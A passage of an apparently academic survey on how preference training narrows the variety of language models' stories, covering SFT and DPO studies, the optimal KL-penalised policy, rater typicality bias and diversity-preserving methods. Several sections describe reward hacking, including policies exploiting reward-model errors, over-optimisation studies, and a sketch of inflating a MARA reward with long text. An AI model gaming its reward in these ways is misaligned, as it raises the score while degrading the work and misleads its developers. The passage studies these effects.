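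| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.523 to 0.546 | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49.2% to 54.6% |

Sixteen stories from the base model amount to about seven different ones, and sixteen from either finished model amount to fewer than three. SFT accounts for 88% of this loss of variety on the Think route and 78% on the Instruct route. The judge's preference for the trained models had also mostly appeared by the end of SFT. DPO then raised the win rate by 1 to 4 points and lowered the distance by a further 0.04 to 0.05.

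The two teams' results may be compatible. Li and colleagues measured variety in style, and gave models a long opening that fixed the characters and situation. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning, gave models a short prompt that left both open, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 rather than Li and colleagues' 1.2. Perhaps SFT mainly narrows what a model's stories are about, and DPO mainly narrows how it tells them. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of variety in the same stories.

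Whether variety seems to fall or rise can depend on how it is measured. Karouzos and colleagues also counted different word sequences, with a correction for length, and the Think route's score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model may have scored low because it repeated itself within a story. Someone who counted only word sequences would have concluded that training made the stories much more varied. Lu and colleagues and Gurung and colleagues measured variety with word counts that have the same weakness.

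### How much the training data matters

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the examples used for SFT determine when a model loses diversity. On average across all 15 tasks, the Think route lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and 4% at DPO, while the Instruct route lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. The researchers attribute the difference to the SFT answers, which came from only two language models on the Think route. Even on the Instruct route, the average loss was larger at SFT, so these figures don't support their conclusion that broader data moves the sharpest drop to DPO.

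The routes also weren't separate, because Instruct began with the Think SFT model, which had already lost most of its variety. The second round of SFT typically recovered 40% of the lost variety across the 15 tasks. For stories it recovered only 12%, raising the distance from 0.240 to 0.276, and even this small advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The second round differed from the first in several ways besides the number of sources, including the removal of the reasoning. An experiment that changed only the number of sources would be a much better test.

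Writing out reasoning before the story isn't the main cause of the lost variety either. When the researchers made the finished Think model skip its reasoning, the distance between its stories rose by 0.046, about 13% of the distance lost in training. Its win rate against the base model fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The RL-Zero versions kept all of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's. None of their rewards was designed for creative writing, so it isn't surprising that the stories hardly changed. The result shows that reinforcement learning on other tasks doesn't necessarily make a model's stories more alike, but it leaves open what a reward for good stories would do.

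### Models chose the preferred answers

The losses at DPO don't seem to reflect readers' tastes, since no readers were involved as far as the published descriptions show. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think route used about 200,000 preference pairs made by a method called delta learning. This method pairs an answer from a stronger language model with one from a weaker model and labels the stronger model's answer as better without anyone comparing the two. The Instruct route added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Li and colleagues don't say where the pairs for the 32-billion-parameter model came from, but it belongs to the same family and probably had similar data.

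These experiments therefore measure the effect of training on preference labels from language models. Human readers might have chosen more or less varied stories. Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment comes closer to testing human preferences, because its reward model was trained on people's choices, but it didn't test how readers' choices would affect stories. A direct test would train two copies of the same SFT model on the same pairs of stories, one with readers' labels and the other with a language model's, and compare the variety of the stories they write.

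### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked at the words in stories to see what the repeated ones have in common, which measures based on embeddings don't show. They gave each of four finished models five very short prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. This produced 20,000 stories averaging about 640 words.

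At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place (lighthouse). None of the prompts mentioned a lighthouse, but 51.2% of the stories have one. Elias appears in 26.5% of the stories, and "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" is the title of 56% of Claude's stories.

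The researchers picked these words because they were the most common names, occupations and places in the stories, so a high percentage is partly a result of the selection. The words are rarer elsewhere, and the size of that difference is better evidence. The table gives occurrences per million words in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary books, and in the stories the researchers found in Olmo 3's post-training data.

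| Word | Generated stories | Contemporary books | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 27.4 |

Models from four developers share these habits, though they differ somewhat in which names they prefer, so someone who switches from one company's model to another's may still get stories about a character named Elias. The prompts were about as open as possible, however, and a request that supplied its own characters and setting would give the model less opportunity to use the name. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts but publish no figures for it.

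It is harder to establish where the words come from. The study's main text states that their frequency in the training data can't explain their dominance. Of 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only about 3,050 contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, but stays far below 88%. Li and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as tracing the recurring names, settings and professions to preference data, and its abstract does say that the words occur in preference data that all current models have probably used.

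The count for DPO also covers only the preferred answer in each pair. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so we also need to know how often Elias appears in the rejected stories. If he appeared in 8% of both the preferred and the rejected stories, the pairs would do little to train the model directly to favour him. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories, and so leaves them with the tamest material. They leave this to future work.

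They didn't sample a base model either, so we can't tell from their study at which stage the pattern appeared. A base model is unlikely to write this way, because the words are so rare in pretraining data. This would be easy to check with Olmo by giving the same five prompts to the base, SFT, DPO and finished versions and counting how often lighthouses appear.

### Counting only the good stories

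Some of the variety that training removes isn't worth keeping. A base model's 16 responses to a story prompt may include a list of other prompts, a story that breaks off and a page of repeated sentences. Few people would want to read these, but they raise measures of diversity because they differ so much from one another.

Shypula and colleagues addressed this objection in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) by counting diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, preference-trained models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs. This reverses the usual finding, but it depends on being able to tell which outputs are good.

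Karouzos and colleagues made a similar calculation for tasks with answers that a program can check. On a set of school maths problems, the average distance between answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the Instruct model. Among correct answers only, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, so about two thirds of the loss remained once wrong answers were excluded. On a set of programming problems, the distance fell from 0.411 to 0.093 overall, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct programs, so about nine tenths of the apparent loss came from the disappearance of programs that didn't work.

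It isn't known which of these tasks stories resemble more. The judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, but that rate doesn't show how many of the base model's stories were good enough to read. Suppose only two in every 16 were, while all of the trained model's were. Someone who asked for 16 stories from one prompt would then get at most two different readable stories from the base model and the equivalent of 2.6 from the trained model, so the trained model would offer more variety.

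The comparison can change with the number of stories. In 160 attempts at the same rate, the base model would write 20 readable stories, which could easily include more than three different kinds. The trained model would mostly repeat the kinds it had already written. Filtering for quality therefore favours the trained model most when someone asks for only a few stories, and less when an editor wants hundreds to choose from or when thousands of people each request one story and post it on the same website.

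## Why raising one score can lower variety and other qualities

Preference training could make a model's stories more alike, or worse in ways the reward doesn't measure, for three reasons. The training objective may favour a narrow range of stories even if every score is accurate. Readers may prefer familiar stories, and an accurate reward model would then train the policy to write them. The reward model may also make errors that the policy learns to exploit. The objective is the easiest to examine, because for a fixed reward we can calculate exactly which policy best meets it.

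### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible stories y. To find the best policy, multiply each story's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Since π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · π*(y), the objective can be rewritten as

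β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a model writes three types of lighthouse story, all stories of one type get the same reward, and β is 0.1.

| Type | Starting probability | Reward | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family secret | 50% | 1.0 | 88% |
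| Ghost story | 30% | 0.8 | 7% |
| Comedy | 20% | 0.8 | 5% |

The family secret's reward is 0.2 higher than that of the other two, so its probability relative to them grows by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. The exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), gives an effective number of types, as the Vendi score does. This number falls from 2.8 to 1.6, while the average reward rises only from 0.90 to 0.98.

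By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that readers would choose the family secret over the ghost story 55% of the time. This slight preference makes the policy write family secrets 88% of the time. The 45% of readers who would choose the ghost story now get one only 7% of the time.

The result depends on the rewards only through r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If β were 1, the share of stories about family secrets would rise only to 55%, and if β were 0.05, it would reach 98%. The formula describes GRPO less accurately because GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, so the effect of a gap between two scores depends on the other stories in the group.

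Anything the starting model could write keeps some probability, because the exponential in the formula is never zero, but some kinds of story can become too rare for users to notice. With β at 0.02, the model would write a comedy about once in 55,000 attempts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means that some stories become impossible.

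### The argument that the objective is designed to collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; published at ICLR 2026 under a slightly longer title) that developers shouldn't be surprised when training reduces variety. They consider the policy that perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce, assuming a fixed reward and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over answers. They count a policy as diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

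Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, a and b, under the best policy:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this β as commonly used.

If two answers have equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. In the lighthouse example, ghost stories and comedies keep their ratio of 3 to 2. Training therefore doesn't make a rare good story more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. The researchers treat this as a second route to collapse, because the starting model may strongly favour one good answer. But in this case training leaves the variety among good answers unchanged.

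When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β can determine which one dominates. In one simulation, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1.0. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. The policy favours the common answer when β is 0.15 and the rarer one when β is 0.10.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and some developers swap the two models in the penalty, hoping to keep more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then

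β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They conclude that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps, not on the direction of the penalty. In the lighthouse example, however, the direction makes a considerable difference. With β at 0.1, the swapped penalty gives family secrets 81% instead of 88%. With β at 0.001, it leaves the other two types a combined 0.25%, or one story in 400, while the usual penalty leaves them about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both policies are narrow, but an editor who asked for several thousand stories would find some comedies from only one of them.

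Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that this choice matters. Their evidence comes from reasoning problems, where training often makes models do better with one attempt but worse with many.

### Training can narrow a model further than the formula predicts

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to output either 1 or 2 at random. A program gave both numbers the same reward, so neither readers' taste nor scoring errors could affect the result. By the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same. But with the ordinary objective, every run except one ended with the model giving only a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured, but sometimes 2. The formula can't explain why runs with the same starting model and rewards ended up with different numbers.

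A likely reason is that these algorithms update the model from answers it has just produced. An answer that comes up more often has its probability raised more often, so even a lucky early lead can grow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that the pressure towards a single answer comes from the goal of maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

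In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the strength of the penalty in a more realistic setting. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train language models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual freedom over the needs of the group. The models increasingly chose the trained side by default. They also got worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it, and a weaker penalty made this loss greater after the same number of training steps. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. The researchers did not test stories, but if the same thing happens there, a user who misses the ghost stories may not be able to get good ones just by asking.

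### Changing the reward to keep every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Developers set a threshold for a good answer and find the good answer z that the starting model was most likely to give. Every good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β · log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)),

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The extra term exactly offsets the starting model's preferences. If the threshold in the lighthouse example is 0.8, the three rewards become 1.00, 1.05 and 1.09, and the best policy writes each type a third of the time. The cost is that the policy no longer has any reason to prefer a story worth 1.0 to one worth 0.8.

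In the number task, many runs with the new reward gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with a reward model and tested it on questions that allow many creative answers. The average number of clearly different answers was 4.0 before training, 4.0 after GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. GRPO caused little loss on this measure, and MARA's gain is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.25. Diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO, and MARA didn't restore it (0.186 and 0.193).

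A policy could also raise its reward under MARA by writing long or strange text, as long as the reward model still scored the text above the threshold. Each added token lowers a story's log-probability under the base model, and MARA adds more reward when that log-probability is lower. If it averages −2 per token, 100 extra tokens lower the story's total by 200, and with β at 0.1, MARA would add 20 points to the longer story's reward.

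### Raters who prefer familiar text

The discussion so far has taken the rewards as given. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks in the preference data for a cause of lower variety. It argues that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better than the alternative, and calls this typicality bias. The argument draws on psychological research, including the finding that people come to like things they have seen often.

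To represent the bias, they use the starting model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is and write the reward as

r(y) = quality(y) + α · log π₀(y),

leaving out a noise term that doesn't affect the result. The weight α is positive if raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β).

Among texts of equal quality, training therefore raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6. If the three types of lighthouse story were equally good, family secrets would rise from 50% to 95%, while ghost stories would fall to 4% and comedies to 0.4%. The effective number of types would be 1.2. An unbiased reward would leave the proportions unchanged.

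*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how strongly the difference in log-probability predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a 17 to 19 percentage point higher chance of being rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

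These figures are good evidence that people rated typical answers as more helpful, but they don't support a power of 6 for stories. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 2,000-token story, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.0003 on the total. This makes the power 1.003, which would hardly change the proportions. The lighthouse calculation also treats each type as if it were a single text.

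The bias could still matter if one type of story used more predictable language throughout. Suppose stories about family secrets averaged a log-probability 0.1 higher per token than other types. Their reward would be 0.057 higher, and with β at 0.1 their share would rise from 50% to 64%.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more typical answer may have been clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to find it more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader check, in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs from four datasets. The same objection applies here, because base models may have learned from their training text what good answers look like. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so not all of these preferences are human.

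This data contains no stories, and fiction readers may have different tastes. On r/WritingPrompts, winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke. But the objective would also amplify a preference for twists, and if a model ended every story with one, its stories would lack variety.

### Whether training changes a model's taste as a judge

Language models often supply the preference labels. If post-training makes a model both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing when it judges, its labels would push the next model trained on them to write even more predictably.

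*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote 20 stories of up to 220 tokens for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured a story's surprise as the natural logarithm of its perplexity under a base model, in nats per token.

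The second column of the table below gives the change in surprise compared with stories by the same family's base model, measured using the other family's base model. The third shows how a judge's probability of picking a story as "better" changes with each extra nat of surprise per token, after adjusting for length. A negative number means the judge prefers predictable stories. The last two columns show how often the judge preferred a story to the same words in random order.

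| Model | Surprise of its stories | Effect of one nat on its choice | Real story "better" | Real story "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 finished | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
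| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The trained models wrote more predictable stories, but how they judged stories hardly changed. The stories in an average pair differ by 0.3 to 0.45 nats per token, so the shift in the finished OLMo-2 model's judgments is about half a percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so the shift could be larger, with an estimated upper limit of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. By the formula above, a consistent shift of 5 points would narrow a policy considerably, so the study doesn't show that the effect is harmless.

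The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training. Models write more predictably at later stages, so a judge that rates later-stage stories higher for some other reason would appear to favor predictability.

When asked which story was "more creative", none of the trained models reliably chose the real story over scrambled text. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated unusual text as creative, whether or not the text made sense. The other trained models mostly chose whichever story came first. A reward based on this question could teach a policy to write nonsense.

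The researchers then tried, without success, to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in how predictable they were. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but it also produced contradictions, such as a river that is on a map and then missing from it. Choosing the least predictable of several ordinary stories also selected some incoherent ones. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. This is a very small sample, but it shows why a preference for predictable text is hard to interpret. Readers may prefer such text because it is familiar or because it makes sense.

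### When the score rises and the stories get worse

A reward model can also fail to reflect what its raters wanted. The classic study of this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained policies on a second, imperfect reward model, the proxy. This made it possible to compare the two scores throughout training without anyone reading the texts. The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell. Training past the gold score's peak is called over-optimisation.

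For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score by a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting value when log d = a/b. A policy therefore loses everything it gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times (e²) what it was at the peak.

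In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given distance from the starting model, but it didn't measurably raise the gold score. The 2024 study found that the same curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

More recent evidence comes from reward models trained on real preferences. Baldo and colleagues, whose story-writing policy put "galactic" into nearly every story, ran a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. A separate benchmark scored the policy on five properties. The table compares the scores of the policy's best checkpoint with its average scores towards the end of training.

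| Property | Best checkpoint | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| Communication problems specific to AI | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |

All five scores fell while the reward rose, but the fifth fell at least three times as far as any other. Meanwhile, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless on its own, so psychologists' choices between pairs of replies did not discourage the repetition.

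### A property that nobody scores has no protection

A quality can also decline when the reward model makes no errors at all, because the reward leaves that quality out. Suppose a reward measures suspense perfectly and ignores coherence, and the starting model writes three kinds of story:

- dull and muddled: 49.5% of stories, suspense 0.2, coherence 0.3
- well constructed: 49.5% of stories, suspense 0.6, coherence 0.8
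- overloaded with twists: 1% of stories, suspense 1.0, coherence 0.2

The formula for the best policy gives these results:

| β | Stories overloaded with twists | Average suspense | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Coherence first rises, because training removes the muddled stories, and then falls well below its starting level. More generally, as 1/β increases, an unscored property changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the policy's current stories. In the starting model's stories, suspense and coherence are positively correlated, as different ratings were in the studies of existing stories. Once the muddled stories are gone, suspense and coherence conflict, because the remaining stories with more twists are less well constructed.

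A developer who stopped at a β of 0.2 would conclude that training for suspense also improves coherence. A KL penalty only determines how far this training moves the policy. Early stopping helps if someone measures coherence and sees when it starts to fall.

Liao and colleagues trained a policy on writing quality alone, and it became worse at following instructions. They attribute much of this decline to the length of its answers, which grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and interpret the growth as exploitation of the reward model. But part of the decline could have happened even with a perfect measure of writing quality, since a text can be well written and still exceed a word limit.

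### How to tell the causes apart

Any test of how reward training affects variety should start from the SFT model, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can change variety without a reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. With enough examples, the model's variety approaches that of the examples. In the paper's experiments on survey answers and computer programs, fine-tuning on human data increased variety in models that were too uniform and reduced it in models that were too varied. So when SFT narrows a model's stories, the most likely reasons are that the example answers were too similar or too few. By contrast, the best policy for a KL-penalised reward stays narrow however much data developers collect.

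To test the effect of the objective, developers could train the same model with the same reward at several values of β and count the types of story it writes. The formula predicts that

log[π(a)/π(b)] − log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] = (r(a) − r(b))/β.

For family secrets and ghost stories, the left side should be 1 when β is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.05. If the measured values match, the objective accounts for the loss of variety, given those scores. If they are higher, the training algorithm is narrowing the model further, as it did in the number task. This test works only if the runs are long enough to approach the best policy and the rewards aren't rescaled within each group.

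This test doesn't show whether the gap of 0.2 between the two types is right. To find out, new readers could compare the starting model's family-secret stories with its ghost stories. If they choose the family-secret story about 55% of the time, the reward model has learned a real preference. If they are evenly split, the gap is an error. It would take about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from 50%, so a preference too weak to show up in most human evaluations of stories so far could still determine what a policy writes.

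If readers do prefer the family secrets, the next step is to test whether familiarity is the reason. That requires equally good stories that differ in predictability, which Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't produce with Zephyr. Human-written stories with existing quality ratings might work better.

Developers could also train several reward models on separate samples of labels from the same readers, then train a policy on each. Habits caused by errors specific to one reward model should differ between the policies, while habits that reflect the readers' real tastes should appear in all of them. Baldo and colleagues found mostly different habits after they retrained their counselling reward model, which suggests that errors played a large part. But they had added preference pairs aimed at the old habits, which could also explain the change. Reward models built on the same language model may also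 share some errors.

A direct test for the "galactic" stories would be to write each one in two versions, one set in space and one not, and compare readers' ratings with the reward model's scores. If only the reward model scores the space versions higher, correcting that error should bring other settings back. If readers also slightly prefer them, a policy trained with a more accurate reward model would still write mostly about space, unless developers raise β or change the reward.

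## Training methods that reward variety together with quality

Ordinary preference training does not reward a model for writing a story that differs from its other stories for the same prompt. Several groups have tried to change this by changing which preference pairs they train on, weighting the pairs, or adding variety to the reward. Another method changes only the prompt.

Developers can already get more variety by strengthening the KL penalty or sampling at a higher temperature, but this usually lowers quality somewhat. A new method reduces the trade-off only if it gives more variety than these settings do at the same quality. If it gives more variety but worse stories, it may do no more than these settings already do.

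### Pairing a rare good story with a common poor one

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how developers pick the pairs for DPO. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Developers usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The new method, DivPO, pairs the rarest answer in a group of good ones with the most common answer in a group of poor ones. A setting, ρ, determines the size of the groups. At 30%, the good answers are those in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the poor ones are those in the bottom 30%.

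Rarity can be measured by probability under the model, by how unusual the words are, or by an LLM judge. The example below uses probability, expressed as surprise in nats per token.

| Lighthouse story | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Family secret | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Ghost story | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Comedy | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Family secret with a rushed ending | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Muddled mystery | 0.10 | 2.6 |

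The rewards span 0.8 points, and 30% of that is 0.24. The good group therefore starts at 0.66 and contains the first family-secret story and the ghost story. The poor group ends at 0.34 and contains the last two stories. DivPO picks the ghost story as the winner and the rushed family-secret story as the loser. The usual rule would pick the first family-secret story as the winner and the muddled mystery as the loser. The comedy is the rarest story but belongs to neither group. If ρ were 50%, the good group would start at 0.5 and the comedy would win.

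Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on "keyword stories", which are only lists of five words that might appear in a story with a given title. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 5,000 titles and had each version write 16 lists per title. The reward model that had scored the training answers also scored these lists. With ρ at 30%, the lists contained 13.6% more distinct words than the starting model's, and their reward was 39.6% higher. Part of the gain in reward may come from following instructions, because lists that broke the five-word rule got zero.

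Compared with ordinary DPO, the same version's lists had 74.6% more distinct words and a 6.4% lower reward. These figures imply that DPO had reduced variety by about 35%. The researchers also tried several β values for DPO and temperatures for the starting model. At any given reward, DivPO produced at least as much variety as these alternatives, so it reduced the trade-off on this task.

The evidence on actual stories is weaker because the trained models didn't write them. The researchers gave the models' keyword lists to the original Llama, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each.

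| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

By this count, no setting beat the starting model on both variety and reward. DivPO mostly offers a choice of how much reward to give up for more variety, although the loss is tiny at settings up to 30%. Nobody asked readers whether they noticed the change in variety or in reward.

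A third task shows when variety can increase with almost no loss of quality. The model had to invent a character's first name, birthplace and job, and every answer in the right format got the same reward. When the researchers updated the pairs throughout training, the average share of different answers rose from 24% to 54%, and almost every answer was valid. One name is as good as another here, so using a rarer one doesn't lower quality, but a rarer plot may well be worse.

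DivPO also depends on the model already writing some stories that are both unusual and good. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, look for such stories in the base model's output. They have the post-trained model rewrite the base model's answers. They then filter the rewrites for safety and instruction-following, and build DPO pairs from those that remain.

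### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the preference pairs but give more weight to those whose winning story differs more from other stories for the same prompt. The pairs come from stories and votes on r/WritingPrompts. For each story, they calculate the average embedding distance from the other stories for its prompt, in meaning, style or both. They rescale these distances so that the lowest is zero and their sum equals the number of stories. Their method, diversified DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by the winner's rescaled distance.

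If four stories have average distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, subtracting 0.20 from each and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Pairs won by the most typical story then contribute nothing to training, and pairs won by the most unusual story count five times as much as pairs won by the second. This wastes a lot of data when there are few stories per prompt. With at most four stories per prompt, the quality score fell. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored it to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the extra variety.

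On 1,000 test prompts, the best version, built on Llama 3.1, wrote stories nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones. Its reward was about as high as that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time. Both measures favour the method somewhat, because the embedding models that set the weights also measured the variety, and the reward model gave the human stories lower scores than those of the chat models.

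The human evaluation is therefore more important. Five of the authors compared sets of four stories for the same prompt without knowing which model had written them. Three of them judged each comparison, choosing the set with the best story and the set with more variety, or saying it was hard to decide. The last column shows how much the judges agreed, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Compared with | Question | Diversified DPO | Other model | Agreement |
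|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Best story | 68% | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | More varied | 100% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Ordinary DPO | Best story | 50% | 34% | 0.27 |
| Ordinary DPO | More varied | 62% | 26% | 0.12 |

The comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weights. Judges picked the diversified set as the more varied one significantly more often, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. Quality did not differ significantly. The question about quality also favours varied sets, because a model whose stories range from poor to excellent can win even if their average quality is low.

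The judges read summaries, which made eight stories manageable but meant they didn't see the prose. In one prompt, a frightened new king is comforted by someone who loves him. Three of GPT-4o's four stories are about a nervous new king or heir. One of the diversified model's stories is about a child who meets spirits while diving. It adds variety but has little visible connection to the prompt.

A later test suggests that the summaries may have hidden serious faults in the stories. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) retrained diversified DPO on their own data and had three people rate full sets of five stories for 30 prompts. The diversified DPO stories averaged 1.79 out of 5 for quality, while those from two other diversity methods averaged about 4.0. According to an LLM judge and some simple checks, only 1.7% of the diversified DPO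 stories were complete, and about 60% contained remarks outside the story. The retrained version may have been worse than the original, so the test doesn't refute Chung and colleagues' result. But a summary could easily fail to show that a story has no ending or contains a stray remark to the reader.

### Multiplying quality by difference

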